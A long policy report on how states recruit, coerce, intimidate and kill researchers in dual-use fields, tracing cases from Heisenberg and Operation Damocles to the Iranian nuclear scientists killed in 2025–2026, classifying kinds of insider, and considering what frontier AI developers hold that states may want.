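# Protecting researchers in dual-use fields from state targeting, coercion and recruitment as insiders

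## What does it mean for a state to target a researcher?

A state targets a researcher when it singles them out for recruitment, pressure, abduction or attack because of what they know or can do. States have done this to weapons scientists since the start of the nuclear age. During the Second World War, Allied and Soviet forces raced to capture scientists who had worked for Nazi Germany. In *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, the political scientists Jordan and Whitlark identify nearly 100 cases since 1944 in which states captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep weapons of mass destruction from an adversary.

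Their definition suits a study of attacks, but it leaves out most of the quieter ways a state can obtain what a scientist knows. A count based on it would exclude an engineer who sells documents to a foreign intelligence service, or a consultant who answers questions for a client using a false name. *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment 2026* (2026), a public assessment by the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS), reports that foreign states are increasingly targeting people inside organisations for espionage. It gives no figures, so the evidence for the trend is the agency's word, but it describes recent cases, and neither of the two that involve a foreign state includes any violence.

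### Research with two uses

Dual-use research has civilian uses but can also contribute to weapons or other serious harm. The usual nuclear example is uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium with a few per cent uranium-235 fuels power stations, and uranium with a far higher share can be used in a bomb. Both levels of enrichment require largely the same centrifuges and engineering skill. Jordan and Whitlark describe Iran's enrichment to 60 per cent as just short of weapons grade.

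In biology, the concern is experiments that make a microbe more dangerous in order to understand it or prepare for it. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, for instance, led teams that altered bird flu viruses until they spread between ferrets, a common laboratory stand-in for people. The results could help health authorities recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, but could also help someone make such a virus. A 2012 US policy applied the term "dual use research of concern" to life-sciences work whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, the environment or national security. The US health department's preparedness office, ASPR, summarises the policy in its *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*.

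In July 2026 the US government replaced that line of policy with its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes, including making an agent spread more easily, changing the hosts it can infect and recreating an extinct agent. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for a campaign group, the virologist Wain-Hobson counts the Fouchier and Kawaoka experiments as prohibited. However, the ban applies only to research within the federal funding system, and officials concede that stopping all such work would take further legislation.

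Dual-use research in artificial intelligence can overlap with biology. Software that helps a laboratory design proteins for medicine may also help someone design a harmful agent that does not exist in nature. The US government's ban does not cover purely computational work of this kind unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The government also promised an interagency group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. The ordinary rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent.

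In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, the security specialists Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer call every technology except nuclear weapons dual-use. That may well be right, but the definition is too broad to identify the people at risk. A state is likely to take an interest in researchers whose knowledge would help it develop a capability sooner, or whose absence would delay a rival.

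### Acquiring knowledge and denying it

A state that wants to acquire knowledge needs the researcher alive and, to some degree, cooperative, because some expertise is never written down and can only be obtained from the person who has it. Somebody has to answer questions, copy files or explain why a process that looks right on paper keeps failing. The researcher may cooperate unwillingly or even unknowingly, since people can reveal a great deal to someone they believe is a colleague or client.

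Denying knowledge to a rival requires nothing of the kind. The researcher may take fright and change jobs, sit in a foreign cell or die, and in each case the rival programme has lost a pair of hands. Jordan and Whitlark report a further argument from those who favour such attacks: that they may deter the state concerned and warn other scientists of the dangers of helping it. On that view the victim's colleagues are part of the audience. (Jordan and Whitlark themselves doubt that the method works well.)

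The wartime captors of German scientists wanted both to degrade Hitler's ability to build a bomb and to gain German expertise for their own programmes. Few other methods serve both aims as well as capture, which stops scientists from working for the enemy but leaves them able to share what they know.

Knowing a state's aim helps those responsible for protecting staff anticipate how it may treat a researcher. A state that wants a researcher's knowledge has reason to keep the relationship friendly and hidden, but that reason no longer applies if the aim is to keep that knowledge from others. A researcher may therefore receive a generous offer from one government and a threat from another over the same work.

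### The range of means

The table sets out the main methods in rough order of severity for the person.

| Means | What the state does | Aim it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Hides who is asking, or what the work is for | Acquiring knowledge |
| Elicitation | Draws out sensitive information through conversation that seems innocent | Acquiring knowledge |
| Paid recruitment | Offers money, status or advancement for information or access | Acquiring knowledge |
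| Coercion | Makes the researcher act by threatening harm to them, their family, their freedom or their reputation | Acquiring knowledge, sometimes sabotage |
| Intimidation | Uses threats or violence as a warning to give up the work | Denial |
| Abduction | Seizes the researcher | Either, or both |
| Killing | Removes the researcher for good | Denial |

In practice the milder methods overlap. NZSIS describes a government employee who answered an online job offer and unknowingly agreed to work for a foreign state. The employee did not tell the government about the second job and did not properly check the company. The employee then shared views that drew partly on the government role. The agency judged that this could do damage even if no classified documents changed hands. The case began as deception, and what followed looks much like paid elicitation.

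Coercion and intimidation are easy to confuse because both work through fear. Coercion forces a researcher to do something for the state making the threat, such as hand over a file, whereas intimidation aims to make the researcher stop what they are doing. Jordan and Whitlark cite the 1980 bombing of an Italian engineer's home and firm, allegedly by Israel's intelligence service, as a warning to Europeans involved in Iraq's nuclear project.

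An employer would order the table differently, because a pleasant two-year consultancy may harm a laboratory far more than a threat that the researcher reports the same afternoon.

The state that applies the pressure may be foreign, or it may be the researcher's own. A government already has leverage over its citizens because it issues their passports, writes the laws they must obey and often controls their relatives' careers. A foreign service has to create that leverage from nothing. When a scientist has emigrated, their country of citizenship is foreign to their employer but not to them. They might take a request from home for a family matter or a civic duty and never think of it as contact with an intelligence service. NZSIS names foreign states, criminals and people hostile to New Zealand as those who might press an insider into causing harm, but an emigrant may not recognise the country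 they still think of as home in that description.

### Four kinds of insider

Once a researcher begins to pass on information, for whatever reason, the employer has an insider problem. Until May 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used "insider" only for a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. It now uses the word for anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. It now defines insider risk as the likelihood that an insider's action or inaction will cause harm or loss, together with the impact. The NPSA explained that its research had found that people can cause harm without intending to, and that most other definitions were based on access, not malice. It also wanted separate terms for everyone who has access and for those who become a threat, because its old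 definition had not clearly distinguished them.

Outsiders value insiders for their access to places and systems, their authority over processes and other staff, and their knowledge of how the organisation works and guards itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets out these reasons in its guidance for nuclear operators, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*. One of the three may be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters who rarely enters a plant could still issue a false delivery order. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Thefts of knowledge are probably harder to notice and count than thefts of material, because copying a file leaves nothing missing from an inventory.

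NZSIS's guidance for employers, *Secure your team*, argues that a harmful act takes motive as well as capability and opportunity. A researcher with sensitive access already has the capability and opportunity, but not necessarily the motive. A hostile state can supply one, or deceive the researcher so that none is needed. Insiders differ mainly in how they acquire their motive.

**The volunteer** took the job in good faith and later decided, unprompted, to misuse it. The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge and ego among the motives. A state may have done nothing more than accept what the volunteer offered.

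**The recruited insider** acts for a reward that someone else has offered. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, judge that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power could do the most harm. They offer no measurement to support this expert judgement, but it is plausible because such a power can tell the insider what to look for and how to stay hidden.

**The coerced insider** acts because someone is threatening them or people close to them. The NZSIS guidance gives the example of a threat to harm the person's family.

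**The deceived insider** does not know that anything is wrong. The IAEA calls this kind of insider "unwitting" and gives the example of an employee who clicks on a malicious link in a message that seems to come from a trusted source.

Some cases do not fit neatly into one of these descriptions. Another of the NZSIS cases falls somewhere between deception and recruitment. A New Zealander advertised a security clearance on social media and received an offer from a foreign state using a cover company. The person suspected that the recruiter was not genuine but carried on because the salary was good. The agency and the employer stepped in to limit the risk.

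Employers also have to guard against careless staff and agents who take a job in order to spy. Martin and Mercer write that most known human insiders turned after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. This describes only known cases, however, and they also point out that the best insiders may never be found.

These distinctions affect which defences work. NPSA's training course, *insider risk mitigation digital learning*, teaches employers that different kinds of insider threat need different strategies. A briefing on fake recruiters may protect someone who would otherwise be deceived, but it does little for someone being coerced through a brother in custody abroad. Heavy penalties might deter a volunteer, but they also give a coerced employee another reason to keep quiet.

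### The coerced insider as victim and risk

Definitions of an insider based on betrayal fit coerced people poorly. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, though they include outside coercion among the possible influences. The IAEA's guidance lists coercion as a motivation alongside money and revenge. Both approaches make sense for someone guarding a reactor or a database, since the loss is the same whether the insider acted out of greed or fear. But they offer little guidance on what the employer owes that insider.

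An employer who sees a coerced researcher only as a victim may offer sympathy but leave their access in place, and the demands can continue. Seeing the researcher only as a culprit is also a mistake, because someone who expects to be dismissed or prosecuted for admitting to a threat has good reason to hide it, and secrecy keeps the threat effective. Colleagues who watch the first case end badly will be less willing to report a second.

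The employer therefore has to meet both duties at once, by quickly reducing what the person can reach in a way that the person can accept as protection. NZSIS recommends confidential, non-punitive channels for raising concerns, and asks organisations to treat an early report as help for a colleague who may be at risk. Limits on access may even make staff safer, if those who make threats understand that one frightened employee cannot deliver much alone. All of this rests more on good sense than on trials. Martin and Mercer, who know the field from the inside (Martin once headed the body that became NPSA), concede that many established personnel security practices have only limited empirical support.

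### What a frontier AI developer holds

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer's most obvious asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them and has enough computing hardware can run the model outside the developer's control, without paying to train it. Someone with access to those files does not need to understand how the weights were produced, so a state that wanted them might take more interest in an infrastructure engineer than in a celebrated scientist.

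Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better or cheaper models. Employees can remember them, and an employer cannot take them back when someone leaves. In this respect, they are closest to a weapons scientist's know-how. Stolen methods could also help a rival build its next model, while stolen weights provide only one model that will become outdated.

Developers also hold information about what they intend to train and when, what an unreleased model can do, and where the safeguards are weak. This information goes out of date quickly, but it comes up easily in conversation, and many more employees know some of it than have access to the weights. The New Zealand employee with the second job gave away similar insights.

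Finally, some staff at these companies deal with officials and ministers. A state might want to use them to learn what another government knows or intends, or to influence it. NZSIS counts giving someone privileged access to people for improper influence as an insider act in itself. A state could therefore have reason to approach an employee who has useful contacts but no technical access.

Most of these assets would attract states that want to acquire them. Denial is easier to imagine when a method is new and only a handful of people understand it. It is harder to imagine for model weights, because the file survives the loss of any one researcher, though an insider with the right access could damage or delete it.

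## Which weapons scientists have states attacked, and how were they chosen?

Jordan and Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases of states targeting nuclear scientists, ranging from threats to killings and running up to 2025. Their article *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, reprinted by Georgia Tech, attributes the attacks to at least four states and lists nine national nuclear programmes as targets. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and the other two states named are Britain and the Soviet Union. Since 1950, scientists working for Egypt, Iran and Iraq have been the most frequent victims.

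The total depends heavily on what one counts. In an earlier talk at NDISC, a security studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, Whitlark put the number of killings at 48. The two figures come from different dates, but they suggest a large share of the cases involve capture, threats or injury. Jordan's CV, hosted by Georgia Tech, lists the underlying study as work in progress, so outsiders cannot yet check how the authors handled doubtful cases.

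A data set of covert acts must also have gaps, and the gaps are unlikely to be random. A scientist who gives up a project after a private threat has good reason never to mention it. If an attacker makes a death look like an accident, it probably enters the record as an accident. Cases are more likely to surface when archives open decades later, or when the victim's government wants publicity, so the list may reflect what gets disclosed as much as what states do. People may also mistake a genuine accident for an assassination. Jordan and Whitlark count ten deaths among scientists in Iran's nuclear programme from 2007 until June 2025, while the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group that follows nuclear programmes, counts six in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*.

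### From Heisenberg to Gerald Bull

The American plan against Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in wartime Germany, is unusually well documented because it stopped being politically sensitive long ago. Tobey (2020) retells it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, drawing on a history by Thomas Powers.

The idea of kidnapping Heisenberg came from fellow physicists. In the autumn of 1942 Victor Weisskopf consulted Hans Bethe, who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Weisskopf then wrote to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project's theoretical work, proposing a kidnapping in Switzerland. Officials ignored the suggestion at first but returned to it after Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 with a sketch that Heisenberg had given him. Bohr thought the sketch showed a weapon, though it most likely showed a reactor. Oppenheimer gave a formal assurance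 that it did not depict a workable bomb, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, decided he had to act anyway.

The Office of Strategic Services, the US wartime intelligence agency, planned to kidnap Heisenberg but shelved the plans before finding him. In December 1944 it sent an officer, Moe Berg, to hear him lecture in Zurich, with orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave any sign that a German atomic bomb was close. He gave none, and at a dinner later that week he lamented that Germany was losing the war, which ended American interest in killing him. The Alsos mission, an American-led unit that followed the Allied armies in search of Germany's nuclear scientists and their papers, captured him in May 1945.

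Nobody doubted that Heisenberg would be a great asset to a German bomb project, but the Allies could not tell what he intended, and the physicists who had studied with him tended to overestimate his part in the German programme. Bethe said in 1993 that the idea of kidnapping Heisenberg may have made some sense in 1942 but made none by 1944, when the Allies knew that little was going on in the German programme. The Americans seem to have remained interested in him even then.

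Operation Damocles, Israel's campaign against the German specialists helping Egypt build missiles, targeted less famous people. According to Ian Black and Benny Morris's *Israel's Secret Wars*, which Tobey cites, Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, assassinated Heinz Krug in 1962 and tried to kill Hans Kleinwächter. Krug headed a German company that helped buy what the missile programme needed. Kleinwächter was an electronics expert who had worked on the V-2, Nazi Germany's ballistic missile. The campaign reportedly included messages meant to deter others. The attribution to Israel rests on a history published thirty years after the event.

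Attackers targeted both the leadership and the suppliers of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1980. Yahya El Mashad, who led it, died in Paris that June after someone beat him in his hotel room. The killer remains unknown, and Tobey names no suspect. The Mossad allegedly bombed the Italian engineer's home and firm the same year. The evidence about who was responsible is too weak to treat the two attacks as one campaign.

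Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer, specialised in long-range artillery and reportedly advised both Iran and Iraq. A gunman shot him dead outside his home in Brussels in 1990. The authorities ruled out robbery because he still had $20,000 on him. Tobey includes the case in his history of states that kill foreign scientists but does not say which state was responsible. Advising two hostile neighbours could have given several governments a motive to kill him.

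Tobey records no warning to El Mashad or Bull, but he gives each man only a line or two, and a private threat would leave little trace.

### Iran from 2007 to 2020

Most of the later cases concern Iran, and two organisations come up repeatedly. The Amad Plan was Iran's nuclear weapons effort of the early 2000s, which officially ended in 2003 or 2004. The Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, its Persian acronym) took on many of Amad's people. Western governments regard SPND as a way of preserving weapons knowledge, whereas Iran says its nuclear programme has always been peaceful.

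| Date | Person | Role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | Ardeshir Hosseinpour | Physicist at the Isfahan uranium conversion plant | Died, reportedly of gas poisoning |
| January 2010 | Masoud Ali-Mohammadi | Physics professor and a leading figure in Amad | Died in a bombing |
| November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Nuclear engineer and a leading figure in Amad | Died in a bombing |
| November 2010 | Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | Physicist who led Amad's work on the device that starts the chain reaction | Survived a bombing |
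| July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Postgraduate in electrical engineering | Died in a shooting |
| January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Deputy for commerce at the Natanz enrichment site | Died in a bombing |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Leader of Amad and founder of SPND | Died in a shooting |

Hosseinpour may not have been attacked. Tobey notes that an industrial accident might explain his death, which went unreported for six days. Rezaeinejad's link to the nuclear programme is firmer, because the head of that programme later confirmed it.

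Iran variously blamed Israel, the United States and Britain for the killings up to 2011, and all three denied it. Tobey called responsibility an unsolved mystery. Later accounts are more definite. FDD (2025), an analysis by the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, states that Israel assassinated five nuclear scientists between 2007 and 2012. Israel has not officially acknowledged killing Fakhrizadeh, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Has Technology That Makes a Nuclear Bomb Look Like 'a Joke'* (November 2026).

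Documents that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 help to explain why some of these men mattered. They include notes of meetings in August and September 2003, when Amad's technical committee was planning how to shrink the project, hide it better and keep its staff. The Institute quotes four participants: Ali-Mohammadi, Shahriari, Abbasi-Davani and the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi. Ali-Mohammadi argued at the meetings for keeping good staff. All four men later died in attacks, two in 2010 and two in 2025. Israel did not yet have the notes in 2010, so whoever chose that year's victims must have had other information.

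Some information about the scientists was also public. In 2007 the UN Security Council placed Abbasi-Davani on a sanctions list as a senior defence ministry scientist, three years before the first attempt on his life. In 2011, when he was head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, he complained to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that sanctions documents had included the names and addresses of scientists, some of whom were now dead. He also demanded that the agency clear its name of helping the killers, though Tobey found no evidence that it had helped them. Fakhrizadeh became more prominent in 2018, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly identified him as a central figure.

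### The open killings of June 2025

Until 2025, states usually hid their part in such killings. On 13 June that year, Israel killed scientists in Iran while bombing nuclear sites and air defences, and claimed responsibility at once. Jordan and Whitlark, writing during the war, put the number of scientists killed at 14 or more.

The Institute later identified 19 reported victims. Israel's military had named 11 of them as senior scientists in Iran's nuclear project, and the names of the other eight come from Iranian media. The Institute could find no public evidence connecting those eight with Amad or SPND. One was an antenna specialist whose work had military uses. Another, Majid Tajan Jari, was a prominent artificial intelligence expert who died of injuries from an explosion in a building opposite his home and may not have been a target. The identity of one reported victim remains unclear,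 because an Iranian government letter describes an AI specialist but the Institute's search found a scholar of international relations with a similar name. The 11 are much better evidence of whom Israel chose than the full list of 19.

An Israeli commander who helped plan the strikes said in Frontline's American television documentary *Strike on Iran* (2026) that planners mapped roughly 100 scientists, analysed them at length and narrowed the group to those they considered most valuable. This is rare evidence about scientists whom a state considered but did not select, although the commander is anonymous and has an interest in presenting the operation as careful.

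The Institute's profiles of the eleven are consistent with his account. Their average age was 60. Nine had worked on Amad, all had ties to SPND, and at least six had been senior managers there. Between them they covered most of what a weapon requires:

- six knew explosives or how to set them off at many points at once
- at least three had expertise in computer simulation relevant to weapons
- four had worked on neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction
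- four knew how to measure what happens when components are tested
- two had links to foreign purchasing.

FDD, relying on unnamed Western government sources, reports that all nine scientists killed in the first strikes had taken part in Amad and that some were still working on weapons. But the IAEA had said in May 2025 that it had no evidence of a systematic weapons programme, and US intelligence agencies had also found no evidence that Iran was trying to build a weapon. The outside evidence of what these men did is therefore stronger for the early 2000s than for 2025.

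Ten of the eleven also held university posts, which is one reason descriptions of them differ so much. Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's nuclear agency, told Frontline that the dead were university lecturers who did not work for his organisation. Neighbours knew Tehranchi as a physicist and president of the Islamic Azad University, and his brother said his field was electromagnetics. Yet the captured documents place him at a weapons-related test in the early 2000s, and the US government has identified him as an Amad supervisor. These accounts are compatible, since according to the Institute, SPND used universities to carry out open research, buy equipment and find recruits.

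The strikes killed many people who were not targets. The Jerusalem Post, reporting an investigation by the *Washington Post* and the research group Bellingcat, describes one strike that killed ten civilians, including a baby. Another hit the home of Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber while he was away and killed a relative. A later strike killed Seddighi Saber and 15 civilians.

### The renewed war of 2026

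The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first wave killed SPND's chairman, Jabal Amelian (Salem and Shalev, *Before winding down the war*, CNN, 2026). According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel's military announced on 3 March that it had struck a partly underground complex where, it said, scientists were developing key weapon components. A strike soon after late March killed Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research.

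The role of Mohammad Reza Kia, whose funeral took place in late March, is less clear. Salem and Shalev found a few research papers, an inactive social media page and a record of doctoral study in nuclear engineering between 2010 and 2017. His mother said an attack had killed him. CNN presents his death as part of the campaign, and an Israeli security source told its reporters that people who could replace the leading scientists were also targets. That would explain why a state might choose a little-known younger man, but the public evidence does not show what Kia did or whether the attackers singled him out.

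Washington and Tehran announced a deal to halt the war on 15 June, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). But The Times of Israel's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the conflict had spread across the Gulf by late November. Nobody appears to have published a careful count of the scientists killed in 2026 that separates intended victims from bystanders.

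Ali Ehsanian, an Iranian AI researcher, died in Nice that year, and Iran's state-aligned Press TV blamed the Mossad, without published proof. Ben Ari (2026), in *Mystery surrounds the death in France*, reported in June that the circumstances were still not public. On that evidence, Ehsanian's death does not belong on a list of state killings.

### Who was chosen

Programme leaders are the most obvious group. El Mashad, Fakhrizadeh and Amelian all headed the organisation or programme that an adversary feared, and Heisenberg came under threat because the Allies believed he held a similar position. Likely successors have also been at risk. Jordan and Whitlark describe the scientists killed in June 2025 as potential successors to Fakhrizadeh. At a lower level, Akbar Motalebizadeh, a former head of an SPND explosives group, and Seddighi Saber, who headed it in May 2025, both died in the June war.

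Rank alone is a poor guide, however. Tobey points out that an attacker has to predict whose skills a programme will need next, which requires close knowledge of secret work. Engineers may matter more than scientists as a project matures, and the technicians who run the machines may matter most. Rezaeinejad was a postgraduate when gunmen shot him. His case fits selection by skill better than selection by seniority, although too little is publicly known about his work to be sure.

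Rare skills seem to have influenced the choice of targets in 2025. FDD describes three of the dead, Abdolhamid Minouchehr, Ahmadreza Zolfaghari and Seyed Amir Hossein Feghhi, as among the few Iranians able to calculate the power of a nuclear explosion. All three had published with Shahriari, who died in the 2010 bombing. We should treat the claim that their skills were rare with some caution, because it comes from unnamed government sources and appeared after the killings it helps to justify. The joint papers are public, however, so the professional ties between these men were visible long before the strikes.

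Krug, Kleinwächter, the Italian engineer and Bull form a separate group of foreign suppliers, all helping, or reportedly helping, another country. An attacker may think foreigners are easier to frighten because they have other work to go to and no patriotic reason to stay. A small programme may also depend on one outside company for something it cannot make itself. Ahmadi Roshan was Iranian, but his commercial job at Natanz suggests that work in buying and supply could make someone a target even inside a national programme.

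States also had to be able to reach their targets. American planners looked to Switzerland because Heisenberg could travel there, and El Mashad and Bull died in Paris and Brussels, away from the states they worked for or advised. All three were probably easier to approach away from a government that could protect them. But Iranian scientists were attacked in their own country from 2010 to 2012, and by 2025 Israel could strike a particular apartment in Tehran. Access may determine when a state attacks more than whom it chooses. Abbasi-Davani, for example, survived an attack in 2010 and was still a target 15 years later.

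Many of the scientists attacked in 2025 had already been placed under sanctions. Going by the Institute's profiles, at least seven of the eleven whom Israel's military named had been under UN or US sanctions, though Seddighi Saber had been for only a month. Governments probably used similar intelligence about the same weapons work to decide whom to sanction and whom to attack, so the overlap does not show that the sanctions lists caused the attacks. For the person named, however, a public listing was evidence that a hostile government knew who they were and considered their work important.

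All of this fits the known victims fairly well, but that is weak evidence, because almost anyone senior in a weapons programme leads something, knows something unusual or travels occasionally. A proper test would compare the victims with similar scientists who were not attacked, and only the Israeli commander's figure of roughly 100 candidates comes close to allowing that. If all eleven came from that group, about one in nine of the scientists whom planners studied were killed. The profiles of the others are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how they differed from the victims.

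### Warnings as a cheaper step

Threatening scientists is much easier and less risky for an attacker than killing them. A message can reach many people at once without anyone getting close to them, and the attacker can deny having sent it. If the threat works, the scientist leaves, and there is no death to anger the public or create a martyr. A state might therefore try threats first and use violence only against those who ignore them.

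In the known cases, threats and violence occurred together rather than in an orderly sequence. The reported messages of Operation Damocles were part of a campaign that also included an assassination and an attempted assassination. In 1980, the warning to Iraq's European suppliers was a bombing. Violence against one person made threats to others believable. Without it, they might have easily dismissed a letter or telephone call.

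Israel used the same approach on a much larger scale during the June 2025 war. It sent threats over social media to far more scientists than it killed, telling them that death awaited anyone who worked on nuclear weapons. It also offered rewards and safety to informants. According to the Institute, the intended effect was to make scientists who joined a secret project fear for their own lives, and possibly their families' lives, and fear that a colleague might expose the work. Strikes on homes had already killed relatives, so families did not need a separate message.

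A company warned to stop supplying a foreign weapons programme usually has other customers, premises to protect and staff who never agreed to take the risk. Its managers can drop one contract and keep the rest of the business, whereas a weapons scientist who heeds a warning may have to abandon a career. That probably made firms such as the Italian supplier attractive targets for pressure, although the public record does not show how many companies withdrew because of it.

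Scientists who quietly leave seldom explain why, which makes individual responses hard to measure and leaves gaps in the data set. In Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market*, Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, suggests that fear could make the successors of the dead less willing to take part in weapons work. Abbasi-Davani, by contrast, became head of Iran's nuclear agency the year after the first attempt on his life, and not long before his death he said on Iranian television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked.

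## Have attacks and warnings stopped weapons programmes, and are they lawful?

Attacks on scientists have probably delayed some weapons programmes, but there is no good evidence that they have ended one. Much of the disagreement about whether they work is over whether a delay counts as success. *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Arab News, includes both views. Lova Rinel, an analyst at a Paris think tank, accepts that killing Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020 delayed Iran's programme, but concludes that the method failed because Iran still has one. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, counts each delay as a gain and says Iran would otherwise have had a bomb long ago.

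### The case that attacks work

The main argument that killing scientists can set back a secret weapons programme is that the people running it, fearing leaks, tell very few others how its parts fit together, which makes those few hard to replace. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that the killings of June 2025 deprived Iran of its most capable weapons specialists and managers. Israel also destroyed a copy of the programme's archive in that war, so any successors would have fewer documents and fewer people to learn from. The Institute considers the losses from killings before 2025 more manageable for Iran in the long run.

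Zarka said the 2025 killings set the programme back by "quite a number of years". He gave no basis for this estimate, and he speaks for the government that ordered the attacks.

Proponents also expect an attack to frighten the survivors. Zarka expects Iranians to hesitate if the state asks them to join a future weapons project. Foreign specialists may leave. Attacks are also meant to influence the state's leaders by showing them how far the other side will go. Damien Cheong, in *Targeted Assassinations* (2012), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, describes the aim as putting surviving decision-makers under enough stress to make them reconsider the policy.

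Tobey thinks killing scientists has modest advantages and serious drawbacks. He concedes, however, that an attacker can deny a covert killing, which may make retaliation less likely than after an air raid. He also accepts that when diplomacy has broken down, a government that fears annihilation may see any delay as a victory.

Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear weapons, also opposes assassination in *Assassination as Non-Proliferation*, but he thinks it could work. He suggests that the Manhattan Project would probably not have had a bomb ready by August 1945 if Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence had died in 1943 or 1944, because they held a great deal of unwritten knowledge and kept up the morale of thousands. Had they died in 1941, others might have taken their places, and by July 1945 the work was mostly done. The effect therefore depends on timing and on the structure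 of the organisation, since even a very large programme may rely on a few people who connect its parts. Wellerstein did not know whether the Iranian victims had played that role.

### The case against

Tobey draws the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project. He writes that if General Groves had died, the US Army could very likely have found another hard-driving manager. Nuclear weapons programmes involve hundreds of key people, and Tobey finds it difficult to imagine a country with enough scientists to attempt a bomb but too few to continue after losing several. He and Wellerstein disagree less than they seem to. The deaths of Oppenheimer and his colleagues might have delayed the bomb by many months, which would have mattered a great deal in 1945, but the United States would probably still have built it.

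Successors may be less able than the people they replace. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former US diplomat who specialised in non-proliferation, told the Associated Press that Iran's substitutes may come from "the next league down" but will get the job done eventually. One Iranian official claimed that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which lost five, admitted that filling the gap would take time, and his account is easier to believe. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear arsenals, thinks that enriched material is the key element and the remaining steps are reasonably well known. If he is right, killing bomb designers removes expertise that a state can rebuild and leaves it with its enriched material, the scarcest ingredient.

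Attacks can also make the attacked state try harder. Jordan and Whitlark note that thousands more scientists may be working in Iran, and that a government can turn the dead into martyrs, gain public support and redouble its efforts. Tobey adds that a programme under attack will tighten its security, so foreign governments will learn less about it. Its leaders may refuse to tell the IAEA which scientist does what, arguing that naming people puts them in danger, but inspectors need that information to check what a country is doing. Tobey also expects killings to harden positions in any negotiation.

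In *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?*, Perkovich (2020), an expert on nuclear policy, suspected that Fakhrizadeh's killers wanted to prevent an understanding between Iran and the incoming Biden administration. He questioned whether Iran had decided to build weapons and, if it had, whether losing one senior official would significantly slow it down. He inferred the motive from the politics of the moment, so it remains a guess. If he was right, the attackers may have cared little about how much time Iran lost.

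### Egypt's missile programme

Egypt in the 1960s looks like the strongest example of intimidation working. Israel's campaign against the German engineers building Egypt's missiles combined a killing, an attempted killing and reported warnings. Most of the engineers had left by the mid-1960s, and Egypt never fielded a reliable missile of their design.

However, West Germany was drawing the engineers home at the same time. Israel pressed the West German government to bring its citizens back, and some of them received job offers there. The threats probably made these offers more attractive, and the offers let frightened engineers leave Cairo without giving up their careers. The missiles also had serious guidance problems, which would have discouraged staff and sponsors in any case.

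To separate these effects, a historian would need to know when each engineer left and whether he had received a threat, an offer or both. If engineers with no other job to go to left soon after a threat, that would be good evidence that fear drove them out. If threatened engineers stayed until an offer arrived, the offer probably mattered more. Without that comparison, the Egyptian case shows at most that threats may help to drive out foreign staff who have somewhere else to go. Job offers and diplomacy might have achieved the same result, perhaps more slowly, without killing anyone.

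### Iran's enrichment before and after the killings

Iran is a harder test because most of its scientists were working for their own country. The table lists the best-known attacks alongside the highest level to which Iran was enriching uranium.

| Period | Best-known attacks | Highest enrichment | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | One disputed death | Up to 5% | UN sanctions |
| 2010–2012 | Four killings and one failed attempt | About 20%, from February 2010 | Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges; oil and banking sanctions |
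| 2013–2017 | None | About 20% until January 2014, then 5% or less | Negotiations and the 2015 nuclear agreement |
| 2018 to May 2025 | Fakhrizadeh's killing | 20% from January 2021, 60% from April 2021 | US withdrawal from the agreement; renewed sanctions; sabotage at Natanz |
| From June 2025 | Open killings during two wars | Unknown | Air strikes on nuclear sites |

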